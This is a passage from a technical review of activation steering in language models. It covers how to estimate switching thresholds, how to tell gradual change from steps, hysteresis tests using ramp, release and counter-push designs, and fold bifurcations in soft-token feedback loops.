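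English, Chinese and Greek text each had a basin, and the English one was the largest. When English activations were rotated toward Chinese, the model's most likely next token was English in the first basin and Chinese in the second.

Under this account, steering should also work better when its strength places each activation at the bottom of the target basin. The paper compares this method with a single fixed strength tuned on 1,000 tokens, and with the best strength for each token, chosen with knowledge of the result.

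| Most likely next token is Chinese | Wikipedia | General web text |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed strength, tuned | 68.1% | 74.8% |
| Strength set by the basin | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Best strength for each token | 79.1% | 82.4% |

Each figure comes from 10,000 tokens. The gain from using the basins is statistically significant but small, especially on Wikipedia, where the tuning data came from. The larger gap to the last row suggests that the best strength varies a lot from token to token.

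These basins are not quite basins of attraction in the sense used so far, because an activation passes through each layer only once and so cannot settle on an attractor. Among the rival explanations, a basin crossing is the closest match. With the input fixed, removing the vector restores the original activation, so this sharp change should also reverse.

### Estimating the threshold prompt by prompt

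Different prompts can switch behavior at different steering strengths, so averaging over prompts can hide abrupt changes. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that the peak in a token's probability depends on the context, and in Bigelow and colleagues' formula, a prompt with more supporting examples needs less steering.

Suppose every prompt switches completely at its own threshold, and the thresholds follow a normal distribution with a mean of 20 percent of the activation norm and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The average across prompts then rises smoothly from 10 percent switched at a strength of 13.6 to 90 percent at 26.4, even though no single prompt changes gradually.

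The remedy is to estimate each prompt's threshold and measure steering strength relative to it before averaging. The experimenter should use half of the replies to find the thresholds and the other half to draw the curve. Otherwise, chance fluctuations line up at the estimated thresholds and make the averaged curve look steeper than it really is.

Bisection is efficient when each prompt gives one fixed output per setting, as when the model always picks the most likely token. The experimenter tests the midpoint of the interval, keeps the half that contains the change, and repeats. Seven tests narrow the interval to less than 1 percent of its original width. A single test can mislead when replies are sampled, so probabilistic bisection keeps a probability distribution over possible thresholds, tests at its median, and updates it after each noisy result. Both methods assume that the behavior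 changes only once in the interval, so the experimenter has to test a coarse grid of strengths first.

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) uses probabilistic bisection to find, for each sparse-autoencoder feature, the steering strength at which replies average 30 out of 100 on a judge's scale. Most replies were either largely on topic or completely derailed, so an average of 30 may describe almost none of them. Plotting the distribution of scores at each setting shows this split. The scores need a graded scale, because yes-or-no scores would form two groups even if the replies varied smoothly.

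### Steps, slopes and what a grid can resolve

A standard way to describe the change is to fit a logistic curve:

p(s) = L + (U − L) / (1 + e^{−(s − s₀)/w})

L and U are the levels before and after the change, s₀ is the midpoint and w sets the width. The curve goes from 10 to 90 percent of its rise over a distance of 4.4w. A step fit is the limit of this curve as w shrinks to zero, with the whole change from L to U at one strength.

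The two fits can differ only if some settings fall inside the transition. If one setting is at the lower level and the next is at the upper level, a step anywhere between them fits perfectly, and so does any narrow enough logistic curve. Placing three settings within the middle 80 percent of the transition requires a spacing of no more than about 1.5w. If the change is a true step, the experimenter can only report the interval between the two neighboring settings where it occurs.

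Sample size limits how well a sweep can detect intermediate levels. With 36 independent replies and a true share of one half, the 95 percent margin of error is about 16 percentage points, and halving it takes four times as many replies. Finding no cases in 36 replies is compatible with a true share of almost 10 percent. For a logistic curve from 0 to 1 with scale parameter w, settings spaced d apart and n replies at each setting, the standard error of the midpoint is roughly √(wd/n), as long as d is not much larger than w.

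Pinto fits a curve only to sweeps with at least five strengths that span at least a factor of four and include the midpoint. Only one of 25 earlier pairs of chat and agent sweeps met this rule. Using a different type of S-shaped curve never changed the sign of the difference between the chat and agent midpoints, but it changed the estimated size of that difference by up to a factor of three. A threshold estimate should therefore come with results from more than one type of curve.

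### A sweep in Gemma

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's Gemma experiment shows how much a coarse grid of steering strengths leaves unresolved. They steered Gemma-2-2B along a sparse-autoencoder feature that activated most strongly on disclaimers about being an AI and comparisons with humans. They added the vector at every token position in layer 20 and sampled 12 replies to each of three introspective prompts, such as "What's a question that fascinates you?".

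A reply counted as first-person plural if its first three sentences contained at least two plural words such as "we" or "our", and more plural words than singular ones such as "I". A separate search checked the whole reply for disclaimer phrases.

| Coefficient | Percent of norm | First-person plural | Disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −400 | −52 | 100% (repetitive) | 2.8% |
| −200 | −26 | 100% | 61.1% |
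| −100 | −13 | 86.1% | 77.8% |
| 0 | 0 | 5.6% | 97.2% |
| +100 | +13 | 0% | 97.2% |
| +200 | +26 | 0% | 97.2% |
| +400 | +52 | 0% | 55.6% |

The plural voice appears in 2 of 36 replies without steering, 31 of 36 at a steering strength of −100, and all 36 at −200. The text at −200 is still coherent. Its lexical diversity, the proportion of distinct words in a reply, is 98 percent of the unsteered level, and 89 percent of replies pass a stricter test for repeated phrases. At −400, diversity falls to 36 percent and no reply passes the test, so the plural voice there is part of repetitive text.

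The change could be about as gradual as the gap between settings allows, even though it looks like a jump because most of it falls between two neighboring settings, 0 and −100. A smooth logistic curve through the values at those settings has its midpoint at −61 and w = 21, so the middle 80 percent of its rise runs from about −14 to −108, which covers most of the gap. The curve also predicts 99.8 percent at −200 and 0.06 percent at +100, which match the data.

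A step explains the data nearly as well. If all three prompts switched at the same strength between 0 and −100, the share of plural replies should be the same at −100 and −200. The observed shares, 31 of 36 and 36 of 36, are borderline evidence of a difference (p ≈ 0.05 on Fisher's exact test). Even that difference is consistent with steps if each prompt has its own threshold. Two prompts could have switched completely by −100, giving 24 plural replies, while the third was partway through at 7 of 12.

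Testing four more settings, −20, −40, −60 and −80, would largely show whether behavior changes gradually or in a single step shared by all prompts. The logistic curve predicts 13, 28, 49 and 71 percent at these settings, while a single shared step predicts about 6 percent on one side and 93 percent on the other. With 36 replies per setting, 49 percent could be distinguished from either value. If intermediate values appeared, the next step would be to check whether each prompt shows them separately. Settings 20 units apart would still be too widely spaced to show the shape of a much narrower transition.

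The apparent threshold also depends on the score. The plural voice passes 50 percent between 0 and −100, but disclaimers fall below 50 percent only between −200 and −400. At −200, at least 61 percent of replies both use the plural voice and contain a disclaimer, so the plural voice has not simply replaced the disclaimers.

### When degraded text looks like a switch

Stronger steering often produces less of the target behavior. Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15, with coefficients from 1 to 20, toward 50 behaviors, including personality traits, formatting habits, personas and impressions of public figures. GPT-4.1 scored each reply for the target behavior, coherence and relevance to the question.

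On average, trait scores rose to a peak at low or moderate coefficients and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell steadily and approached zero at the largest coefficients. A minority of behaviors, mostly formatting, benefited from stronger steering. Impressions of public figures did worst and deteriorated early.

Coherence scores fall along the declining half of such a curve, which suggests that the judge finds less of the trait because the text no longer makes sense, rather than because the model has switched back to its original behavior. The coefficients are also hard to compare between behaviors, because each vector was a raw difference of means and could have a different length.

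Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen raised the coefficient on one feature in the Qwen model, and the share of replies using philosophical vocabulary went from 49 percent at 0 to 51 percent at +500 and 1 percent at +1,000. But at +1,000, 89 percent of replies were degenerate, mostly repeated words or strings of unrelated words.

Automatic checks can miss such damage. Steering a different Qwen feature at +500 cut disclaimers from 88 percent to 34 percent. A standard detector for repeated words and very short replies flagged nothing, but lexical diversity had dropped to 46 percent of normal, and only 12 of 96 replies had no recycled phrases, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

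Measuring how surprising the text is to the unsteered model did not help either. Repetitive text scores well because it is easy to predict, while a coherent change of voice scores badly. Comparing lexical diversity with that of unsteered replies to the same prompts worked better, but it can miss immediate repetition of single words, so the two kinds of detector work best together.

In *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026) use models that write code to demonstrate a separate problem with differences of probabilities. Their score is the total probability of tokens typical of a target language, such as Rust or C#, minus the total for tokens typical of Python. On a Python prompt, the score starts well below zero. They steered selected components of each model with coefficients of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8.

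| Score on a Python prompt | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B toward Rust | −0.73 | −0.36 | +0.01 | +0.87 | +0.84 |
| CodeLlama-7B toward C# | −0.69 | −0.93 | +0.35 | +0.10 | +0.16 |
| CodeLlama-7B toward Rust | −0.69 | −0.64 | −0.78 | −0.76 | 0.00 |

In the first row, the score crosses zero by strength 2, but a Rust token becomes the most likely only at 4. In the second row, the score crosses zero, but a C# token never becomes the most likely. In the last row, the score ends at zero, which would also happen if almost all the probability had moved to tokens on neither list. Recording the sum of the two probabilities as well as their difference would show whether it had.

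Steering made a target-language token the most likely token in nine of 45 combinations of model, language and setup. Four of those nine needed a coefficient of 4 or more, a range where the generated text became repetitive. Kumar and colleagues also steered prompts unrelated to the target language. In Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a coefficient of 4 or more toward C# put over 120 pieces of C# syntax into replies that should have contained none, while the score on the Python prompt never rose above −0.76. Kumar and colleagues therefore require a shift in the score, a new most likely token and no effect on unrelated prompts before calling a change a switch.

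Fitting a curve across settings where the text has broken down can shift the estimated threshold. In one of Pinto's sweeps, the agent's response to steering toward refusal reached 0.995 at a strength of 30, then fell to about zero at 43, after the text had broken down. The logistic fit placed the midpoint at 37, where the response was falling. This made the agent appear to need 20 units more steering than chat, but its measured response first crossed one half at a strength about 4 units lower than chat's did. Pinto excluded the sweep from the main analysis.

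## Reversing and releasing steering during generation

The steering sweeps described so far restart from the same prompt at every strength, so they cannot show hysteresis. Testing for it requires changing the strength while the model generates a single text, so that text written as the strength rises is still in context as it falls. The text and its cached activations are then the state carried from one strength to the next. A ramp raises the strength in steps and then lowers it, a release switches steering off partway through, and a counter-push applies the vector with the opposite sign once the behavior has changed.

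### Ramp, release and counter-push

*When Regulation Has Memory* (2026) contains a good template for a ramp, although it studies a simulated controller rather than a language model. A target value rises from 0.15 to 0.45 and falls back within one run of 30,000 steps, without a reset at the turning point. With a language model, the experimenter could raise the steering strength from 0 to 40 percent of the activation norm and lower it again, generating several replies at each strength. The behavior score should cover only text written at the current strength. A score that covers the whole transcript will lag behind the strength and produce a loop even in a model whose output doesn't depend on its earlier text.

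*Non-Markovian Collective Motion from Self-Regulated Perceptual Dynamics* (2025), which presents a physics model of moving groups, measures the size of the loop as the absolute area between the upward and downward curves, after discarding the first readings at each setting. With sampled text, this area is positive even when there is no hysteresis. For example, if the true share is one half in both directions and each reading comes from 20 replies, the average absolute gap is about 0.13. A signed area (downward score minus upward score, added up over the settings) averages to zero in that case, so it is safer. It's best to compute it separately for each run.

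A release is simpler to carry out. In the feedback rule from the first section, m' = tanh(K m + h), we set h back to 0. With K = 0.8, text that has settled at m = +0.69 under h = 0.3 falls to +0.06 within ten steps. With K = 1.5, the same push holds m at +0.94, and m falls only to +0.86 after the release because the French state exists without any push.

The push must last long enough to carry the text across the border between the basins. If the K = 1.5 system starts in its English state, a push of 0.3 brings m to −0.16 after eight steps and +0.07 after nine. The text returns to English if the push stops after eight steps but goes on to French if it stops after nine. A behavior that reverts after one early release may still have a second stable state, so the experimenter needs to try several release times.

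A counter-push measures how stable the new behavior is. English text during the counter-push is weak evidence of a switch, because the push itself favors English, so the behavior should be measured after the push ends. In the K = 1.5 rule, a counter-push of −0.1 leaves the French state in place, and m returns to +0.86 afterwards. A counter-push of −0.3 restores English if it lasts at least nine steps. The weakest counter-push that works, given plenty of time, marks the lower edge of the hysteresis loop, here h = −0.2075. A ramp that stops at zero would miss this edge, so the downward half should continue to negative strengths.

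Each design needs the same four controls, applied slightly differently.

| Control | Ramp | Release | Counter-push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputed cache | Reprocess the text at the present strength before each reply | Reprocess the text with steering off, then continue | Reprocess the text with steering off, then apply the counter-push |
| Unsteered model, steered text | Continue from the text at each stage of the ramp | Continue from the text at the moment of release | Continue from the text at the end of the counter-push |
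| Steered model, neutral text | Start at each strength from neutral text of equal length | Apply the original push to neutral text of equal length | Apply the counter-push to neutral text of equal length |
| Random vectors of equal norm | Repeat the whole ramp | Repeat the push and release | Replace only the counter-push |

After steering is released, recomputing the cache is the same computation, apart from rounding, as giving the steered text to an unsteered model, so one run serves as both controls. During a ramp the two controls differ, because the cache is recomputed with steering still on at the current strength. Starting a model from neutral text at that strength shows the effect of the steering without the history. If its score matches the downward ramp's, the history made no difference at that strength.

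Steering with random vectors is an important control because damaged text may keep later replies odd even after steering stops. In the counter-push design, this control also helps check whether any disturbance as large as the counter-push would have restored the old behavior.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token, so that differences between outputs come from the steering strength alone. It also includes a run at zero strength, which reveals any difference between the software that produced the original replies and the software that does the steering. For a ramp, the zero-strength run should be as long as the ramp.

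However, greedy decoding can lead to repetition loops in long texts. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, decoded 320 tokens greedily from each of 40 prompts, and 37 of the texts ended in a loop. This happened with both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. These are small, old models, but a greedy ramp should still include a check for repetition, which could otherwise be mistaken for a stable behavior.

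### Releasing two neurons

Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, tested releasing steering during generation on two behaviors, each controlled through a single neuron. A neuron in a transformer's feed-forward layers adds a fixed vector to the activations, scaled by how active the neuron is. Liu added a chosen multiple of that vector, so this is ordinary steering with a vector taken from the model's weights. The neuron in Qwen3-4B switches English replies to Chinese, and the one in Llama-3.1-8B makes the model multiply two numbers when the prompt asks for their sum.

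Liu states the dose as the cosine of the angle between the steered activation and the neuron's vector. The vector is nearly perpendicular to the unsteered activation, so a steering strength s, as a fraction of the norm, gives

cosine = s / √(1 + s²)

A cosine of 0.20 corresponds to a strength of 20 percent, and 0.70 to 98 percent.

At cosines from 0.30 to 0.70, the language neuron changed the reply from the first token, even when the prompt told the model to answer only in English. The arithmetic change took eight tokens to appear, and stronger steering did not speed it up. For comparison, Liu steered with ten random neurons from each layer, chosen to have vectors of similar size relative to the activations. None of them produced either change, and the model still replied with correct sums or fluent English.

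After steering was released, 8 to 33 percent of the arithmetic change remained, compared with 83 to 100 percent of the language change.

To find out what kept the model writing in Chinese, Liu gave it an opening in Chinese and let it continue without steering. It continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts, compared with 0 of 12 from a baseline opening. A difference this large would arise by chance about once in 100,000 times (Fisher's exact test). Liu concludes from this result and from a counter-push that the persistence comes from the generated text, not from a neuron held in a second state, and calls the effect in-context momentum.

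The evidence against a latched neuron is strong. A feed-forward neuron has no memory of its own, since the model recomputes its activity for every token, so any latch would have to work through the cached activations. In the runs that began with a Chinese opening, steering had never affected the cache, yet they stayed in Chinese about as often as the runs in which steering was released. With only 12 prompts, cached activations could still make a small contribution, but the text alone is clearly enough to keep the model writing in Chinese.

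The system could still have more than one stable state. Liu presents momentum as an alternative to bistability, but the two are compatible if the text counts as part of the system. At zero steering strength, the same model continues in Chinese from a Chinese opening and in English from an English one. This comparison is one setting of the paired fresh-start sweeps described earlier, and the result is what bistability predicts. The release runs also show hysteresis in the ordinary sense, because a released model and a never-steered model are at the same strength but write in different languages.

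It is unclear whether the model's later Chinese output helps keep it writing in Chinese. The opening stays in the input throughout, so a model that only matched the language of its first sentence would give the same result. The truncated transcript described earlier would test this, because it eventually drops the opening. Another test is to insert an English sentence and see whether the model returns to Chinese.

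Repetition loops show that repeated text can make further repetition more likely. In each cycle of a loop, Farid measured the repeated token's smallest lead over the highest-scoring alternative, in logits (the scores a model computes before turning them into probabilities). In GPT-2 small, the median lead rose from 0.36 in the second cycle to 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. Raising the sampling temperature whenever a loop began cut the share of looping texts from 68 to 6 percent, but 94 percent of the texts were still repetitive. Farid attributes the remaining repetition to the text itself, since temperature changes only the randomness. Farid suggests steering against such loops as a next step but has not tried it.

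The arithmetic change may have reverted because a single wrong answer gives the model much less to imitate than a passage of Chinese does. The timing of the release could also matter, because if steering stops before the eighth token, the model has not yet written the product and the text contains nothing to sustain the change. Releasing the steering at several points before and after the eighth token would separate these explanations.

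### When the text may not be the carrier

Liu's result for language need not apply to other behaviors. *One Token Can Be Enough* steered only the last prompt token, or five tokens starting there, and then stopped. Across four Qwen and OLMo models, this brief steering often kept much of the effect of steering every token. It could even control whether the model put its final answer to a math problem in a box after writing out its reasoning.

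The generated text is a less obvious carrier of the effect here, because the reasoning may look much the same whichever format follows. The keys and values stored for the steered tokens remain available until the end of generation, so they could plausibly carry it. The paper notes that its experiments cannot distinguish a persistent internal state from an effect passed on through the generated words. Recomputing the cache without steering, soon after steering stops, would largely settle the question. The formatting effect would disappear if the stored activations were carrying it, and survive if the words written so far were enough to sustain it.

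An experimenter can also release steering within a single forward pass. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) adds a vector at one layer and subtracts it at a later one, leaving in place whatever the layers in between computed. If the model had quickly converted the vector into a representation of its own, the effect should survive the subtraction. In all 14 cases, across a Qwen and a Llama model, the task-specific effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late. Much of it first survived at layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. The effect therefore still depended on the added vector through most of the network, which is evidence against a quick internal latch for these tasks. The result does not show what carries over to later tokens through the cache.

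### What long delays near the threshold show

Liu's second argument against a hysteretic switch is that the language change takes longer to appear near the threshold, which Liu reads as a sign of a continuous transition. The onset time, the number of tokens by which at least half of the 12 prompts have switched, fell from 96 to 24, 8, 3 and then 1 as the cosine rose from 0.20 to 0.28.

But long delays also occur just past a fold, where the system lingers near where its stable state used to be. The delay scales as 1/√d, where d is the distance past the fold, so it doubles when d falls to a quarter (the next section derives this law). Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, found behavior close to this law in a language model fed its own continuous output, but notes that ordinary generation, where the text keeps growing, is a different system. Farid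 reviewed about 200 papers and found no study of such delays in generated text.

Liu's onset times do not fit the fold law either. Liu's own fit puts the threshold at a cosine of about 0.15, so the two ends of the range are 0.05 and 0.13 above it. If the delay is proportional to d raised to the power −z, the two points give

z = ln(96/1) / ln(0.13/0.05) ≈ 4.8

A fold would give z = 0.5. The delay at 0.20 would then be only 1.6 times the delay at 0.28, but the measured ratio is 96.

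This estimate of z depends on the threshold, but no reasonable threshold brings it down to the 0.5 that the fold law predicts. Liu saw no switching below a cosine of about 0.18, and using that value as the threshold gives z = 2.8. Getting z = 0.5 would require a threshold less than 0.00001 below 0.20. Using steering strength instead of the cosine gives z = 4.6, and halving the longest onset time gives z = 4.1.

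The simplest continuous transitions do not fit any better. Their multiplier approaches 1 in proportion to the distance d from the threshold, so the delay grows as 1/d and z is 1. Liu reasonably uses the fitted curve only to locate the threshold and does not treat its exponent as meaningful. The only remaining evidence is that delays increase near the threshold, which happens in both kinds of transition.

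It may be possible to explain the data without a transition. Successive onset times fall by factors of 4, 3, 2.7 and 3. If the doses were evenly spaced, this decline is close to exponential, and an exponential has no threshold. It would occur if the model had a small chance of switching at each new token and each equal increase in steering multiplied that chance by a constant. The log-odds formula of Bigelow and colleagues implies this scaling for small probabilities. Farid derives a similar law for leaving a repetition loop. At low temperature T, the probability of leaving in one cycle is roughly proportional to e^(−Δ/T), where Δ is the logit lead of the repeated token. If Δ falls linearly with steering strength, the expected wait falls exponentially.

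Liu used greedy decoding, so random sampling cannot have caused the switches. The variation would have to come from the text itself, with the model switching to Chinese more easily at some points in a reply than at others. If this account is right, extending the trend to a cosine of 0.18 gives an onset time of about 300 tokens. A shorter run would then show no switching at 0.18 even if there were no threshold there. Much longer runs just below the apparent threshold would help to test this.

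More fundamentally, the onset experiment cannot show hysteresis because it starts a separate run from the original prompt at each dose. Only the release results provide evidence about hysteresis, and they favor it for the model and text considered together.

### A sweep that nobody seems to have run

No study on arXiv, where most of this research appears, seems to have increased and then decreased the strength of a steering vector while a model generated a single ordinary text, though one may exist elsewhere.

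*Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) comes fairly close to this kind of test, but the experimenters built the memory in. They gave language-model agents an explicit mood variable and measured the area between its decline and its recovery. An agent without the variable had an area of zero by construction. Simple persistence of the mood gave an area of 4.36. Adding momentum raised it to 6.85, and more momentum raised it to 21.19. Inertia can therefore produce a large loop without a second stable state.

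Liu's language neuron would be a good candidate for a full ramp, because its upward threshold is already known, at a cosine near 0.2, and the model usually continues in Chinese after steering returns to zero. The ramp would still need to measure the negative strength at which English returns, if it does. The switch to Chinese took 96 tokens at 0.20, so each setting near the threshold would need several hundred tokens.

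Reversing the sign of this neuron's vector may not favor English, though, and could instead damage the text. The experimenter should first check that a negative push makes neutral, mixed-language text more English while keeping it coherent. If it does not, a vector built from the difference between English and Chinese activations would probably work better for the downward half, as long as the experimenter uses that same vector throughout the ramp.

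## Following stable states in a model fed its own continuous output

Jones treated steering strength as the control parameter of a language model that carries only a single vector from one step to the next. Because this state is so small, one can compute the model's stable states directly, follow each one as the steering changes, and check for a fold using the model's derivatives instead of the shape of a curve.

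### The soft-token map

In ordinary generation, a model gives every token a probability, picks one, and reads that token's embedding (its input vector) at the next step. Jones's loop instead feeds back the average of all token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. Researchers call this average a soft token. If "it" has a probability of 0.6 and "there" has 0.4, the next input is 0.6 times the embedding of "it" plus 0.4 times the embedding of "there".

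The input is always the same prompt followed by one soft token x, and each new soft token replaces the old one:

F(x) = Σ p_t e_t, where p = softmax(z(x)/T)

Here e_t is the embedding of token t, z(x) is the model's logits for input x, and T is the temperature. Most of the results come from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, whose embeddings contain 896 numbers. The steering vector is the difference between the mean activations for eight philosophical sentences and eight neutral ones. It is added after a middle layer at every position, including those in the prompt. Steering strength is again a fraction of the typical activation norm and never exceeds 0.12 in the scans.

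The fixed window makes this an autonomous system, meaning that the same rule applies at every step. Tokens attend only to earlier positions, so the prompt's stored keys and values do not depend on x. Once the steering strength and temperature are set, x alone determines the next x. In a growing conversation, the input gets longer at every step, so the full state can never return exactly to an earlier value. The paraphrasing loops described earlier also replace their whole input each time, but an experimenter cannot change a sentence by an arbitrarily small amount and see whether the change grows.

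The loop can settle on a single soft token or a repeating cycle of them, or it can become chaotic, never repeating while small differences keep growing. Jones reads a cycle as text by listing the most probable token at each step. One two-step cycle reads "is it is it", and a three-step cycle repeats a blank line followed by "The existence".

Both cycles can exist at the same setting. At a strength of 0.0642 and T ≈ 0.70, the loop stays on "is it" if it starts there, but the standard starting vector leads to "The existence". For a nearby setting (0.06468, T ≈ 0.71), Jones used interval arithmetic, which rigorously bounds every rounding error, to prove that a two-step and a three-step cycle both exist and attract nearby states. The proof relies on the software being correct, and it guarantees attraction only within extremely small neighborhoods of the cycles. Still, it establishes bistability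 in a complete pretrained transformer more firmly than any sweep of sampled text could.

### How the derivative splits

Whether a small difference grows depends on the derivative of the map. In models that use the same embeddings for input and output, as this one does, it is a product of three factors:

DF = (1/T) · Σ_p · J

J is the network's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how the final hidden state responds to a small change in x. Σ_p is the covariance of the token embeddings under the next-token distribution, so it measures how spread out the competing tokens are. The inverse temperature 1/T multiplies both.

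Suppose all the probability is on two tokens, with p on one and 1 − p on the other. The covariance is then proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at even odds and 0.0099 when one token has 99 percent, so the loop is about 25 times as sensitive at this stage in a near tie as in the 99 percent case. Lowering the temperature increases 1/T, but it also usually gives the leading token nearly all the probability, which shrinks the covariance faster than 1/T grows. At high enough temperatures the whole map contracts, leaving only one attractor. Jones's formula guarantees this only at a temperature over a thousand times higher than any at which the unsteered models in the long temperature sweeps were chaotic.

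The steering vector is constant, so its derivative is zero. It acts by changing which tokens are close in probability and how the later layers respond. Jones compared chaotic loops with nearly unsteered ones at the same temperature and found that the readout (the step from hidden state to soft token) stretched small differences about 13 times more per step, while the network's contribution barely changed. Along the same recorded states, combining the steered readout with the unsteered network also made small differences grow faster, while combining the unsteered readout with the steered network slowed their growth.

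The two-token case leads back to the feedback rule m' = tanh(K m + h) from the first section. Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, assumes that the logits change linearly with the mixture of two tokens. If u is the share of the first token minus the share of the second, then

u' = tanh((b + L u)/2)

L measures how differently the two tokens predict what follows, and b is a shared bias. This is the same rule with K = L/2 and h = b/2, so two stable mixtures become possible when L exceeds 2. Backour measured L in Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B-it and found it mostly above 2, with b much smaller. When L was rescaled with a temperature, the system amplified an initial imbalance above roughly L = 2 and erased it below that.

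These measurements do not show that either model has two stable states. L and b changed at every step as the context grew, and Backour mixed the two tokens' logits after the network, so the network could not distort the mixture. Real networks do distort mixtures they receive as input. When Backour gave a model blends such as one half "blood", one quarter "grass" and one quarter "sky" and asked for the color, the answer was on average 99.5 percent "red".

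Whether a cycle is stable depends on the derivatives of all its steps, multiplied in order. The eigenvalues of the product are the cycle's multipliers, and the cycle attracts nearby states if all of them are smaller than 1 in absolute value. In one eight-step cycle, every step stretched some direction, by factors from 1.2 to 21, but the full cycle shrank every direction. A model amplifying a small change in one step is therefore poor evidence that its behavior is unstable.

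### Separating basin crossings from lost states

If a sweep restarts this loop at each setting, a switch from one family of cycles to another could mean either that the starting state now lies in a different basin or that the original attractor has disappeared.

To tell these apart, Jones mapped one region of steering strength and temperature eight times, on a grid of 49,152 settings. Four maps were fresh-start sweeps, one from the standard starting vector and three from other starts. The other four were continued sweeps. Across the eight maps, Jones found two families of attractors. In one, the model writes "is...", and in the other it writes a blank line followed by "The...". Both families were present at 9,675 settings, about 20 percent of the grid. The true number could be higher, because eight maps can miss attractors with small basins.

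Jones then examined eight places where the standard start changed family.

| Finding | Places | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Both families attract on both sides | 2 | Basin crossing |
| One family ends | 2 | Lost attractor |
| Unresolved | 4 | Either remains possible |

A continued sweep separates the first two cases because it carries a state from the old family past the switch. If the loop keeps writing the old text there, the old attractor still exists and only the outcome from the standard start has changed. If the loop cannot stay in the old family even when started in it, the family has probably ended. Eight places are too few to estimate how common each case is. Four of them remained unresolved, so the method often needs follow-up even when the model has no sampling noise.

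A family can end without a fold. Along one line of settings, the family called "The existence" doubled its period repeatedly and became chaotic, and then the chaotic attractor disappeared. Identifying a fold requires checking that the multiplier reaches +1.

Jones examined a basin boundary more closely in a smaller region. The fresh-start map has a sharp edge there, but the same two attracting six-step cycles exist on both sides of it. Runs from the standard start reach one cycle above the edge and the other below it. The edge vanished when every run started from the embedding of a random token instead, whereas an edge caused by a fold would have stayed in place.

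The delays at this edge also differ from those at a fold. Close to it, the loop lingers near a third, unstable cycle whose largest multiplier is 1.2625. A small deviation grows by that factor every six steps, so each time the starting distance from the edge shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.72), the delay should grow by

6 / ln(1.2625) = 25.74 steps

The measured increases were 25.78 and 25.75 steps on the two sides, so the delay grows by about 470 steps as the temperature's distance from the edge shrinks from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹⁴ (on a log₁₀ scale). Over the same range, the inverse-square-root delay at a fold would become 10,000 times as long. Long delays near a jump are therefore ambiguous until the experimenter measures how they grow.

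### The fold of the "is it" cycle

At T ≈ 0.77, the "is it" cycle attracts nearby states up to a steering strength of 0.06279827. At that strength, it meets an unstable two-step cycle and both vanish in a fold. Counting two steps of the loop as one iterate makes the fold easier to study, because the cycle then becomes a steady state.

At the fold, the largest multiplier equals 1 to within 3.1 × 10⁻¹³, and the next largest is only 0.037 in absolute value. Deviations in every other direction die out quickly, so one coordinate u along the critical direction describes the slow motion. Expanding the map around the fold gives its normal form, the simplest equation with the same local behavior:

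u' = u + aε + bu²

where ε is the steering strength minus 0.06279827. Jones calculated a = −4.834 and b = −25.4285 from the network's first and second derivatives. Both are nonzero, as a fold requires, and their product is ab = 122.93.

Below the fold, ε is negative and u' = u has two solutions, the attracting cycle and its unstable partner. The attracting one has the multiplier

1 − 2√(ab|ε|)

The stable cycle's multiplier is 0.78 at a distance of 0.0001 below the fold, so a small deviation takes about 18 iterates to fall to 1 percent of its initial size. At a distance of 0.000001, the multiplier is 0.978 and the same decay takes about 205 iterates. As a check, Jones used the formula to estimate ab from the stable cycle's multipliers alone and got 123.1, which agrees well with the value from the derivatives.

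Above the fold, no steady state remains nearby, but each iteration still moves u only slightly. *Generalized saddle-node ghosts and their composite structures in dynamical systems* (2026) describes the ghost left by the vanished state, where the flow is slow and keeps the direction it had at the fold. The slow flow causes a long transient.

To find how long the passage takes, let v be u with its sign reversed, so that both coefficients become positive and v increases. One iterate adds |a|ε + |b|v². Where the steps are small, we can treat the number of iterates n as continuous:

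dv/dn = |a|ε + |b|v²

The time to travel from far below the ghost to far above it is then

n = ∫ dv / (|a|ε + |b|v²) = π / √(abε)

For ε = 0.0001, √(abε) is 0.111 and the passage takes about 28 iterates, or 57 steps of the loop. For ε = 0.000001, it takes about 283 iterates. These counts follow the inverse-square-root law used earlier to judge Liu's onset times. *Vortex breakdown in a hydro turbine draft tube swirling jet* (2026) reports the same scaling in a simulated flow of water.

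The formula assumes a very long channel around the ghost. Jones timed passages across a finite channel extending 0.1/|b| ≈ 0.004 on either side, which changes the integral to

n = (2/√(abε)) · arctan(0.1/√(abε))

| ε | Long channel | Finite channel | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 164 | 143.8 | 144 |
| 0.00001 | 90 | 70.4 | 71 |
| 0.00003 | 52 | 33.8 | 34 |
| 0.0001 | 28 | 13.2 | 14 |

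The long-channel formula gives twice the measured value at ε = 0.0001, although the normal form is accurate there. An experimenter therefore has to report where the timing starts and stops.

The ghost also affects the text the loop writes beyond the fold. In narrow ranges of steering strength, the loop settles on longer cycles, and each range closer to the fold adds another pair of words. At a strength of 0.071674, the cycle reads ". This is there is a is a". At 0.063335, it has 20 tokens, including seven repetitions of "is it". The distances of these ranges from the fold shrink roughly as 1/N², where N is the number of pairs, as expected if each pair is one more iterate near the ghost. The evidence for this exponent is weaker than that for the passage times, because a more flexible fit gives exponents from 2.13 to 2.45.

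### A test without fitted constants

In *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, Kim (2026) applied the same theory to small networks that repeatedly pass an internal state through one block. Kim trained them to decide whether a signal was positive or negative and to remember the decision after the signal disappeared.

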